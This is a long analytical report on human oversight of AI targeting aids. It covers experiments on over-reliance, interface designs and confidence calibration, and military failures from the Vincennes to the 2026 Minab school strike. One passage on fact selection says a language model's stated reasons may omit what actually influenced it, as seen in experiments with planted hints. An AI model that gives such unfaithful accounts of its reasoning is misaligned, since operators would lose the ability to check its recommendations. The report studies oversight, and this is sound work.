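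Any fact that could reverse the decision belongs on the first line, because the commander may not open the page. In the original depot example, the date was two clicks away and the commander did not look. The page can help a commander settle a doubt that the first line has raised, but not the most important doubt about the compound, which is why the three-line version mentions the drone.

How much to show at first also depends on the task. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, proposes matching the design of explanations to the user's expertise, the risk and the time pressure. The framework draws on earlier research and on workshops with interface designers. By this reasoning, a crew facing a missile might see one line, while officers planning a strike days ahead could start with three lines and the image. An expert analyst may prefer the image to a written description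 of it.

The layout should probably stay the same from one recommendation to the next, so that operators know where to find the date and notice when it is missing. Hood provides some indirect support in two other experiments, in which 260 people recruited online decided whether to produce imaginary films with advice from a supposed AI system. Some practised with advice in words, such as "likely", and then received percentages, or the reverse. Among people whom the experiment had led to feel inexpert, those whose format switched accepted more of the advice. The effect fell just short of statistical significance in the first experiment, but a similar pattern appeared in the second. Judging films from posters is very different from targeting, and the task had no right or wrong answers, so the study can show only that an unfamiliar format may encourage deference.

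### Does whoever selects the facts steer the decision?

A short explanation leaves out nearly everything, so whoever decides what stays in has considerable influence. "Two long sheds, rows of lorries and a fence, like most known depots" and "one image, three years old, current use unknown" are both true of the compound, but a commander is more likely to approve the strike after reading the first. A supplier who has promised faster targeting, or a headquarters that judges its staff by the number of strikes, could choose that description without lying.

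The objection is correct, but it also applies to longer explanations. Somebody decides what comes first on the full page, and a commander with 15 seconds will read little else. Showing only the label and the score is also a selection, and a particularly poor one. Armed forces cannot avoid steering the decision to some extent, so they need to decide who selects the information and by what rule.

One safeguard is to settle the rule for choosing facts before anyone knows which case it will apply to, so that no one can pick convenient facts for a particular strike. The designer could rank facts by how many planted errors they exposed in tests, as in the fifteen-second example, and tell operators how the ranking works. The people who approve the rule should not be those whose success depends on a high number of approvals.

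The rule would still not be neutral, because someone has to decide how many wrong rejections to accept in order to prevent one wrong approval, which is a judgement about the value of lives and military advantage. The rule also depends on which errors the tests include. If every planted error involved an outdated image, the rule would always put the image's date on the first line, and a clue that the lorries were inflatable decoys would end up on the page. A force would need to repeat the tests as new kinds of error were discovered.

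Another safeguard is to show the strongest fact for and against the recommendation. For the compound, that would mean a few words about the sheds and a few about the date. But every recommendation would then come with an objection, and a weak objection may look as serious as a strong one. Objections of this kind did not make Bansal and colleagues' participants significantly more accurate. Showing how often the same fact accompanied past errors might help operators tell serious objections from trivial ones, but it would take longer to read.

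The problem is harder when a language model selects the facts separately for each case. It may choose different facts for two similar compounds, and no one can inspect the rule it followed. Its written reasons may also omit what influenced it, as they did in the experiments with planted hints. A force can limit these risks by having a fixed program select the facts and using the language model, if at all, only to phrase them.

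## Which interface designs make operators check?

Operators can ignore even a well-chosen explanation. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes them think before accepting a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements. Some forcing designs reduce over-reliance in the laboratory, but participants usually also reject some good advice. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers in short sessions.

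### Deciding first, waiting, or asking for the advice

A commander who has to enter an answer before seeing the software's label must at least look at the picture. An enforced delay gives the commander time to form a view, but the commander may not use it to think. If the advice appears only on request, the commander can also decide without it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three of every four meals. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, others had to wait 30 seconds, and others had to click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well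 participants chose the ingredient to replace. The last row is estimated from the others.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs stopped people from following a quarter of the wrong suggestions they would otherwise have followed. But people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The estimate suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice, which agrees with Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the experiment. If the same rates held for a system that was right 90 percent of the time, forcing would prevent 16 wrong approvals per 1,000 recommendations and cause about 45 wrong rejections. It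 would be worth using if a wrong approval did more than about three times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked them slightly less, but that difference was not statistically significant. However, people who liked their version of the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An armed force that chooses an interface by operator preference may therefore choose the one that does least to stop operators from following wrong recommendations.

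Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their result doesn't establish that each one works by itself. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested advice on request separately. Eighty people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. When they had to ask for the AI's answer, they did so for 27 percent of pairs. They did no better overall than when the answer was shown immediately, and slightly worse on the pairs the AI got right. They asked when they were unsure, and then tended to follow whatever the AI answered.

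In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. This saves time, and people rejected only about 4 percent of the AI's right answers, compared with 6 percent when they saw every answer immediately. But they ended up agreeing with more of its wrong answers, about 38 percent compared with 28 percent. In a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so they saw no disagreement and didn't look again.

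People who decide before seeing an AI's recommendation can still misjudge when to change their answer. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants answered first and then saw an AI recommend the opposite. They abandoned a right answer 24 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 26 percent of the time. When the AI seemed more socially understanding, they switched more often in both cases, abandoning 32 percent of right answers and correcting 39 percent of wrong ones.

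Even a very short delay in showing the AI's advice might help operators catch its mistakes. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports a British defence-funded experiment in which 17 people watched the ground from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A coloured marker gave the AI's opinion. When the marker was wrong, people were correct 50 percent of the time if it appeared at once and 61 percent if it appeared about a second later. When the marker was right, their accuracy was no lower with the delay (90 percent, compared with 87). However, the delayed AI was also more accurate (90 percent, compared with 78), and participants could answer before its marker appeared. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the delay from these other two differences.

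Forcing designs can also fail, and because they rely on people making an effort, they may do least for those who most need them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on those decisions, and they did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found something similar when both ingredients had to be right, although such people did get better at choosing which ingredient to replace.

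### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that forcing only postpones the recommendation, because the system still gives one answer and the reasons for it. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which removes unlikely options and then shows evidence for and against any remaining option the user wants to examine. For the compound, a commander could ask about "depot" and then about "warehouse". The long sheds would be evidence for both, and the rows of lorries would support "depot" somewhat more.

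The proposal draws on research into how people make good decisions. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A screen that shows only reasons for its own recommendation gives operators little help in finding evidence against it.

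*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared three designs with 302 lay people, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence, without being told which price level it supported. A third saw the evidence for and against each price level.

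| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Average time for the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and evidence | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| Evidence without its label | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for and against each price | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence on every price greatly reduced agreement with wrong predictions and only slightly reduced agreement with correct ones. Miller had expected evaluative AI to demand more mental effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that people may prefer a simple recommendation for that reason, but participants did not take significantly longer. However, the AI in the experiment was wrong far more often than an armed force would accept. With a system that was right 90 percent of the time, the same rates would mean 21 fewer wrong approvals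 and 60 more wrong rejections per 1,000 predictions. As with Buçinca and colleagues' designs, a wrong approval would have to do about three times as much harm as a wrong rejection to justify the change.

The design does not protect operators against misleading evidence. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and in a smaller follow-up experiment everyone who saw it chose "medium". The evidence about the compound could also mislead, because it all comes from the old photograph. The photograph's age weakens the case for every option, so the screen would have to show the date separately from the arguments for "depot" and "warehouse".

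Experts may use such a system differently from novices. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills had 11 doctors and 10 medical students diagnose children's forearm fractures and choose treatments. Everyone used both a system that recommended an answer and one that commented on the user's own hypotheses. The effect of the type of system did not differ significantly between doctors and students. The researchers thought that students coped worse without a recommendation in cases the system got wrong, but with 21 people this is only a reason for a larger study. A note below their results also contradicts their text on the direction of the difference.

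### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score could direct attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong, if people could take it at face value. They can do so only if the score is calibrated, which means that it matches how often the system is right:

Pr( recommendation is right | score = p ) = p

If a system gives 1,000 labels a score of 90 percent, about 900 of them should be right. A commander can then use the score to make decisions. If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the commander should approve only when the score is above about 91 percent, so a label with a score of 90 percent needs further checking.

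But a score can be calibrated on average and still mislead in the cases that matter. In an invented example, every label has a score of 90 percent.

| Newest image | Labels | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a month old | 800 | 40 | 95% |
| More than a year old | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

A supplier could truthfully report that the system is calibrated even though a commander with an old image should expect it to be wrong three times in ten. The testers must also compare the labels with what was on the ground when the commander had to decide. If they compare the labels with what the photograph showed, the system will appear calibrated even when every old record is out of date.

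There is little experimental evidence that showing a confidence score helps much. Buçinca and colleagues showed one group how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and this group did not differ significantly from people who saw only the explanation. Bansal and colleagues' experiments cannot show what a score adds, because everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw a score. Kokje and colleagues tested a related number, the percentage similarity between two faces, on 77 people. It had no overall benefit, whether shown automatically or on request. Three earlier studies they cite also found that similarity scores did not make people accept fewer wrong answers.

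When the AI was right, people who asked for the similarity score did worse than those who saw it automatically. Kokje and colleagues think that people asked for the score when they already doubted the AI, and that seeing it did not reassure them. A calibrated score might do better because it would estimate the probability that the AI is right, which a similarity score does not. Even if operators never saw it, a calibrated score would be useful for deciding which recommendations someone should examine more closely.

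### Warnings and less condensed data

A warning is the easiest remedy to add, since it needs only a few sentences. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested one on 93 people, nearly all students, who chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, with three deliberate errors per job that participants could find only by opening further pages. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. Another read that data protection law made participants responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it.

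The warned group opened more of the detailed pages for the first job, an average of 15 against 8 in the unwarned group, and spent longer on the most detailed level for the second job. The warning did not significantly change most other measures of checking or the number of good applicants people chose. But the warned group rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72, so an armed force that asked operators whether a warning had helped might get the wrong answer. Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on their checking or their choices.

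This experiment found no improvement in decisions, although De Vries and colleagues cite it as evidence that awareness of errors leads to better ones. Participants in every group already chose more than four of the five best applicants, which left little room for improvement. Those who checked more chose better, so an experiment with a stronger warning or a harder task might still show a benefit.

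Kupfer and colleagues also compared a single matching score with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality, which should make it easier to notice which part of a judgement is wrong. People shown separate ratings spent 75 seconds longer on the first page for one job and 43 seconds longer for the other, but they did not check more elsewhere or choose significantly better applicants. The researchers recommend avoiding highly condensed scores, but this result doesn't support that advice. The separate ratings may not have helped because they came from the same faulty assessment. Similarly, a commander who saw three scores instead of "90 percent depot" still wouldn't know when the satellite passed.

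### Training people to know the situation and the system

Training can give operators knowledge that applies to many recommendations, without adding anything to the screen. In the best result so far, from Skitka's simulator, a lesson about errors made people follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice events the aid missed. The West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice is weaker evidence for training, because they were also better at the task.

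Operators also need to know what is happening and where the system makes judgements of its own. In a study by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, 90 people decided whether to land a probe on Mars. The two main decisions were whether conditions allowed a landing and whether the proposed path was safe enough. Some participants saw the positions of satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry before judging the path. Others began with the path, as operators might with a system that shows only its result.

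People who saw the conditions agreed with the AI's judgement 80 to 95 percent of the time before learning what it was, compared with 60 to 85 percent for the others. The AI was always right, so this suggests that people who understand the situation can reach the right answer by themselves. Those who saw the conditions also changed their answers to match the AI less often, but they did not lose good advice, since about 90 percent of final decisions agreed with the AI in every group. Srivastava and colleagues call the less frequent changes a reduction in over-reliance, although every change to the AI's answer was a correction. The experiment could not show whether people would have caught an error by the AI.

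An important decision point for the compound comes when the software uses a three-year-old picture as evidence of what is there today. An operator who knows the software does this will look for the picture's date, even if nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of teaching people about an AI system. Sixty people, mostly regular video game players, searched for hostile targets alongside an AI-controlled aircraft. One group first read six pages about how the AI worked, another practised with it for one round, and a third group did neither. Those who read about the AI found sophisticated strategies soonest but took too few risks to score highly. Those who practised experimented more but felt they understood the AI less well. In interviews, 23 participants valued knowing how the AI made decisions and 13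 valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses, but most found its exact formulas too complex to use.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents with structured practice and free experimentation. The game did not test whether people rejected wrong recommendations, and the readers' caution suggests that teaching people about a system's weaknesses could also make them reject good advice. Practice should probably include cases where the system fails. Kupfer and colleagues suggest building deliberate errors into the system and pointing them out when users miss them. A live targeting system would need a safeguard to prevent planted targets from being sent to a weapon.

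### A second AI as a critic

A critic is a second AI system that looks for reasons to reject the first one's recommendation. The operator can then start from a specific objection instead of searching for one. An objection is useful if it is more likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose a critic reviews the 1,000 labels in the calibration example using the same images as the first system. The 60 errors with old images are all outdated records, and the other 40 errors are misread images. The critic is a different model, so it notices half of the misreadings. It objects to 10 percent of all other labels. Its objection rate is the same for outdated records as for correct labels because the outdated images look just like images of real depots.

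The critic would raise 116 objections: 20 to misread images, 6 to outdated records and 90 to correct labels. A label with an objection would be wrong 22 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, so the critic does add information. But it would miss 54 of the 60 outdated records, and a commander might treat the lack of an objection as a second opinion that the label is right. A one-line rule that flagged every image more than a year old would find all 60.

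A critic could catch errors in the evidence itself, such as the outdated records, if it could search recent patrol reports or request a new photograph. A differently trained model given the same evidence can help only with errors in reading it. Running the same model again with an instruction to be critical is likely to add even less, because it may misread the same images in the same way.

People who use the same source can make the same mistakes. Baker and colleagues combined their participants' answers into simulated groups of eight. When the fast marker was wrong, the groups were only 74 percent accurate, because it had led many members into the same mistake. With the slower, more accurate AI, members' mistakes differed enough for the groups to be right every time.

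A critic may also lead people to reject good recommendations. A language model told to object can usually produce a fluent objection, and 90 of the 116 objections in the example concern correct labels. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, evidence against the AI's answer did not make people significantly more accurate. An objection such as "no image since the spring three years ago" gives the operator something to check, while "the identification may be unreliable" adds doubt to any label, right or wrong.

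### Which recommendations get a pause?

Pausing on every recommendation would waste effort on routine work. Miller accepts that plain recommendations may be better when little is at stake or time is short. A pause is most useful when a mistake could kill people and the operator has both time and evidence to check. An operator who spends thirty seconds looking only at the old photograph will not discover that the army has left, so the interface should also offer an action during the pause, such as ordering a drone flight.

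The rule for choosing which cases get a pause greatly affects how long the pauses take and how often they involve an error. In the calibration example, a 30-second pause on all 1,000 labels would take more than eight hours, and one pause in ten would involve an error. Pausing only on the 200 labels with old images would take 100 minutes, and three pauses in ten would involve an error. Those pauses would cover 60 of the 100 errors, leaving the other 40 without a pause. A force would probably also want a pause before any strike likely to kill civilians, however recent the image.

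Operators are poorly placed to decide when to pause. Those in Kokje and colleagues' experiment asked for advice when they felt unsure, but operators won't feel unsure about mistakes they haven't noticed. A commander under pressure to strike more targets may be tempted to switch the pauses off during an offensive, when wrong recommendations may be most frequent. Someone who is not accountable for the number of strikes should therefore set the rule for pauses, and any suspension should expire automatically and leave a record of who ordered it.

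Some people also need to be slowed down more than others. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied decisions about tutoring, found that novices followed the AI more readily even when it was wrong, while experienced tutors sometimes rejected its correct suggestions. A step meant to slow down novices could therefore lead experts to reject good advice. Swaroop and colleagues' results likewise suggest requiring people who over-rely on AI to give their own answer first.

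Responding to even a well-chosen pause can become a habit. An operator who has found nothing wrong in a hundred pauses learns to press the button when the timer runs out while thinking about something else. An operator who has to enter a first answer can type "depot" every time, and one who has to write a reason can paste in the last one. The log will then record a careful check that never took place. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who receive so many warnings that they start to ignore them.

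The experiments on forcing are too short to show how quickly forced pauses lose their effect. Buçinca and colleagues' participants answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, while a watch officer may see the same pause for months. To slow the decline, a military can remove pauses in which operators never find a problem and replace them with checks that require a fact from outside the recommendation, such as the date of the newest image. The operator has to look up the date to enter it correctly, even if they type it without thinking.

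### The designs compared

Unless otherwise noted, the table compares each design with showing the recommendation immediately. An empty cell means the experiments described here did not measure that effect. The tasks differ too much to rank the designs by these percentages.

| Design | Time added | Errors caught | Good advice lost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first, then see the advice | 14 seconds per case with timers, 3 without | Over-reliance fell from 59% to 44% with timers; no significant change without | | Fair: Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people, invented medical task |
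| Decide first, wait 30 seconds or ask (results combined) | 30 seconds for the wait | Wrong advice followed fell from 64% to 48% | Right choices when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67% (estimate) | Mixed: Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people; no benefit in a psychiatric task with 373 |
| Advice only on request | | No significant change | Slightly more | Fair: Kokje and colleagues, 80 people |
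| Decide first, see the advice only after a disagreement | | Fewer: agreement with wrong answers rose from about 28% to 38% | Less: fell from about 6% to 4% | Fair: Kokje and colleagues, 86 people, few AI errors |
| Advice delayed by about a second | 0.9 to 1.6 seconds before the advice | Accuracy with wrong advice rose from 50% to 61% | None apparent | Weak: Baker and colleagues, 17 people; the slower AI was also more accurate |
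| Evidence for and against each option | No significant change | Agreement with wrong predictions fell from 74% to 53% | Rose from 18% to 24% | Fair for lay people (302); too few experts to tell |
| Confidence prompt or similarity score | | No significant change | No clear change | Fair for these displays; calibration itself not tested |
| Warning about system errors, compared with no warning | 17 seconds on the most detailed level for one of the two jobs; otherwise no significant change | No significant change in decision quality | | Weak: Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people, easy task |
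| Less condensed data | 43 to 75 seconds on the first page | No significant change in decision quality | | Weak: same experiment |
| Lesson about errors, compared with being told one can verify | | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of 6; missed events unchanged | | Fair: Skitka, 144 students |
| Awareness of the situation and decision points | | | No significant change | Weak: Srivastava and colleagues, 90 people, AI never wrong |
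| AI critic | | | | |
| Pauses only for selected recommendations | | | | |

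## What do the known military failures show?

Most volunteers in the experiments on interface design lost little by accepting a wrong recommendation. Military failures involve trained operators and real deaths, but each happened only once, and governments have published detailed inquiries only into the older ones. For each case, we need to know what the operators saw, how long they had to decide, what evidence of the error existed at the time, and whether a better explanation would have revealed the error.

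### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

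Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending and gaining speed. One of them had also read a military code, probably because his equipment was still picking up signals from the airport, which military aircraft also used.

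Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. An officer warned him that the aircraft might be commercial. The crew member who consulted the ship's timetable of civilian flights missed Flight 655, which had left late.

Aegis displayed the right altitude, but only as a number on a small screen. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched did not show altitude. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended examining whether these screens could show "ascending" or "descending". One such word would probably have exposed the false reports of a descent, even in the middle of a battle. It might not have saved the airliner, because the crew would still have had the military code to support their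 belief. Fogarty also thought stress and fixation on the task may have distorted how the crew took in the data.

*Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters*, by Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma (2001), discusses another possible source of confusion. The airliner's track number changed during the encounter, and its old number went to a distant American aircraft. Anyone who typed in the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

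The crew did not over-rely on Aegis, which never recommended treating the airliner as a fighter. They needed a display that made a change in altitude obvious, because they had no time to subtract one reading from another. A more accurate radar would not have helped them.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, the Patriot's software had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were not limited to the types Iraq was likely to use, and were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land.

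The Patriot crew had about one minute. They checked for an identification signal and received no valid reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The board found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. Other units had a wider view of the air traffic, but the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

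An explanation could have made things worse. "Speed and angle match an anti-radiation missile" would have been true, but it would have made a crew more confident in the classification if they did not know how often a landing jet also matched. "Matches a general missile profile; a landing aircraft can look the same" would have been more useful, but someone would first have had to discover that overlap in testing.

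On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. An explanation of why the system classified the jet as a missile would not have shown the officer that readying the launchers amounted to approving the shot.

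The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, and called for operators to be more involved, supported by new software, displays and training. But in the actual war, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

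With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of missile warnings false. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false warnings alongside those for the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be false. A crew who knew only that the software was right about 99.99 percent of aircraft would trust those warnings far too much.

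### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the Lavender system in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 10 percent were wrong, and approved the system for wide use.

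If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male could catch only the women among them. Abraham's sources said the system sometimes marked people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. An explanation that gave the date of the phone data and the evidence for the phone's current owner might have exposed such a mistake, but an analyst could hardly have followed it up in 20 seconds.

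The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. Later reporting has also disputed Abraham's account.

The two sides may disagree partly because the military described what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources described what they did under pressure. A requirement to examine each target independently does not show how long anyone spent doing so. Unlike in the Vincennes case, the public has no recordings to compare with the two accounts.

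### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, next to a military base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Casualty counts differ. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian harm, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. In April an Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156, including 120 students, after earlier reports of 168. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen quotes an Iranian state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults.

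The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, though anyone can examine the satellite images and the school's public records.

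Those images leave little doubt that the site had changed. A fence went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared, according to a *New York Times* report carried in Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website, according to a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. An image from December 2025 apparently showed people playing in the schoolyard, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), summarising a CNN report.

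The officers planning the strike apparently saw the building identified as a military target. According to the *New York Times*, the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded it that way when it passed the information to Central Command. The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026) adds that in March investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached the command, or whether the agency had newer data.

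Bloomberg's June investigation, which the *Los Angeles Times* also carried, partly explains the failure. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019. But the analyst's digital tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The imagery used for the target was reportedly seven years old.

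In July CNN reported that the system had warned commanders about old data. Three unnamed sources said that senior officers bypassed repeated warnings that they should re-verify the intelligence, for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that these alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. According to Xinhua's summary, Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Some lower-priority entries were a decade old when the war began.

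#### How much time was there?

There is far more time to check a fixed site than an approaching aircraft. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the compound had probably been on a list of possible targets compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

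The pressure that CNN's sources describe was real for the people under it, but much of it seems to have come from their own headquarters. At ten minutes per target, about 21 people could have looked at a public map and searched for a website for each of the first day's 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. Even if a commander had only a few seconds for the final approval, somebody could have done these checks days earlier.

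The military may have lacked the staff for this checking. A former Pentagon official quoted by TribLive said the no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack, were known to be out of date, and work on updating them had stopped after staff cuts. Central Command denied reports that it had only one person on the task but gave no details. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

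#### Did people rely too much on Maven?

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. O'Connor includes over-reliance on AI among the causes that media reports have attributed to US officials, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Albergotti's sources instead blame human analysts, who they say missed either the changes in the images or public information about the school. They say AI would probably not have made this mistake.

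These accounts are compatible if the error was in the database before Maven used it. Maven could then have ranked the target correctly by its own rules and helped someone plan the strike within minutes. People may have relied on it too much by assuming that a target on its list had already been properly checked. No public evidence shows that anyone made this assumption, or that Maven rather than a planner first proposed the site.

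Maven's image recognition is also hard to blame, because even perfect recognition of the objects in a seven-year-old image would not have shown who was in the building that morning. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly and human analysts 84 percent. These figures are old, and they only measure how well objects were identified.

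Albergotti's sources are probably right that software could have found the changes, since it is good at comparing two satellite images. But they also say reviewers would request a computer comparison only if something looked odd.

#### Would a better explanation have revealed the school?

A warning that the image was seven years old and that an analyst had reported changes in 2019 would have given a reviewer a specific reason to look again, and a recent image would then have shown a schoolyard. The software could not have displayed the analyst's report, because it was in a tool the software could not read. Someone would have had to connect the two systems first, not just reword the explanation.

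If CNN's sources are right, the platform already showed commanders that the information was out of date, and they approved the strikes anyway. A warning that applies to many targets does not indicate which of them is a school, and people who must deliver a full list by a deadline may treat it as a formality. A more specific warning might have been harder to dismiss. A rule that stopped anyone from approving a fixed site with expired information would have depended less on how a hurried officer interpreted the warning.

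#### Checking after the strike

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not on whether a person or a machine decides. Cohen reports that the checks on the Minab strike were still incomplete in early July. The military had finished the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week but had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said the lack of a third stage was unprecedented for such an important strike.

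A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disagreed. The investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April, but according to the sources only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed. Commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used that information to check their own lists for the same mistake.

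### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg's September investigation as summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

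These changes address the reported cause better than a more detailed explanation of Maven's reasoning would have, because public maps and websites provide evidence that the target database lacked. They would have been enough for Minab. They will help less with a clinic that opened last month or a workshop with no website. Public information also soon becomes outdated in a country where people can hardly get online during a war.

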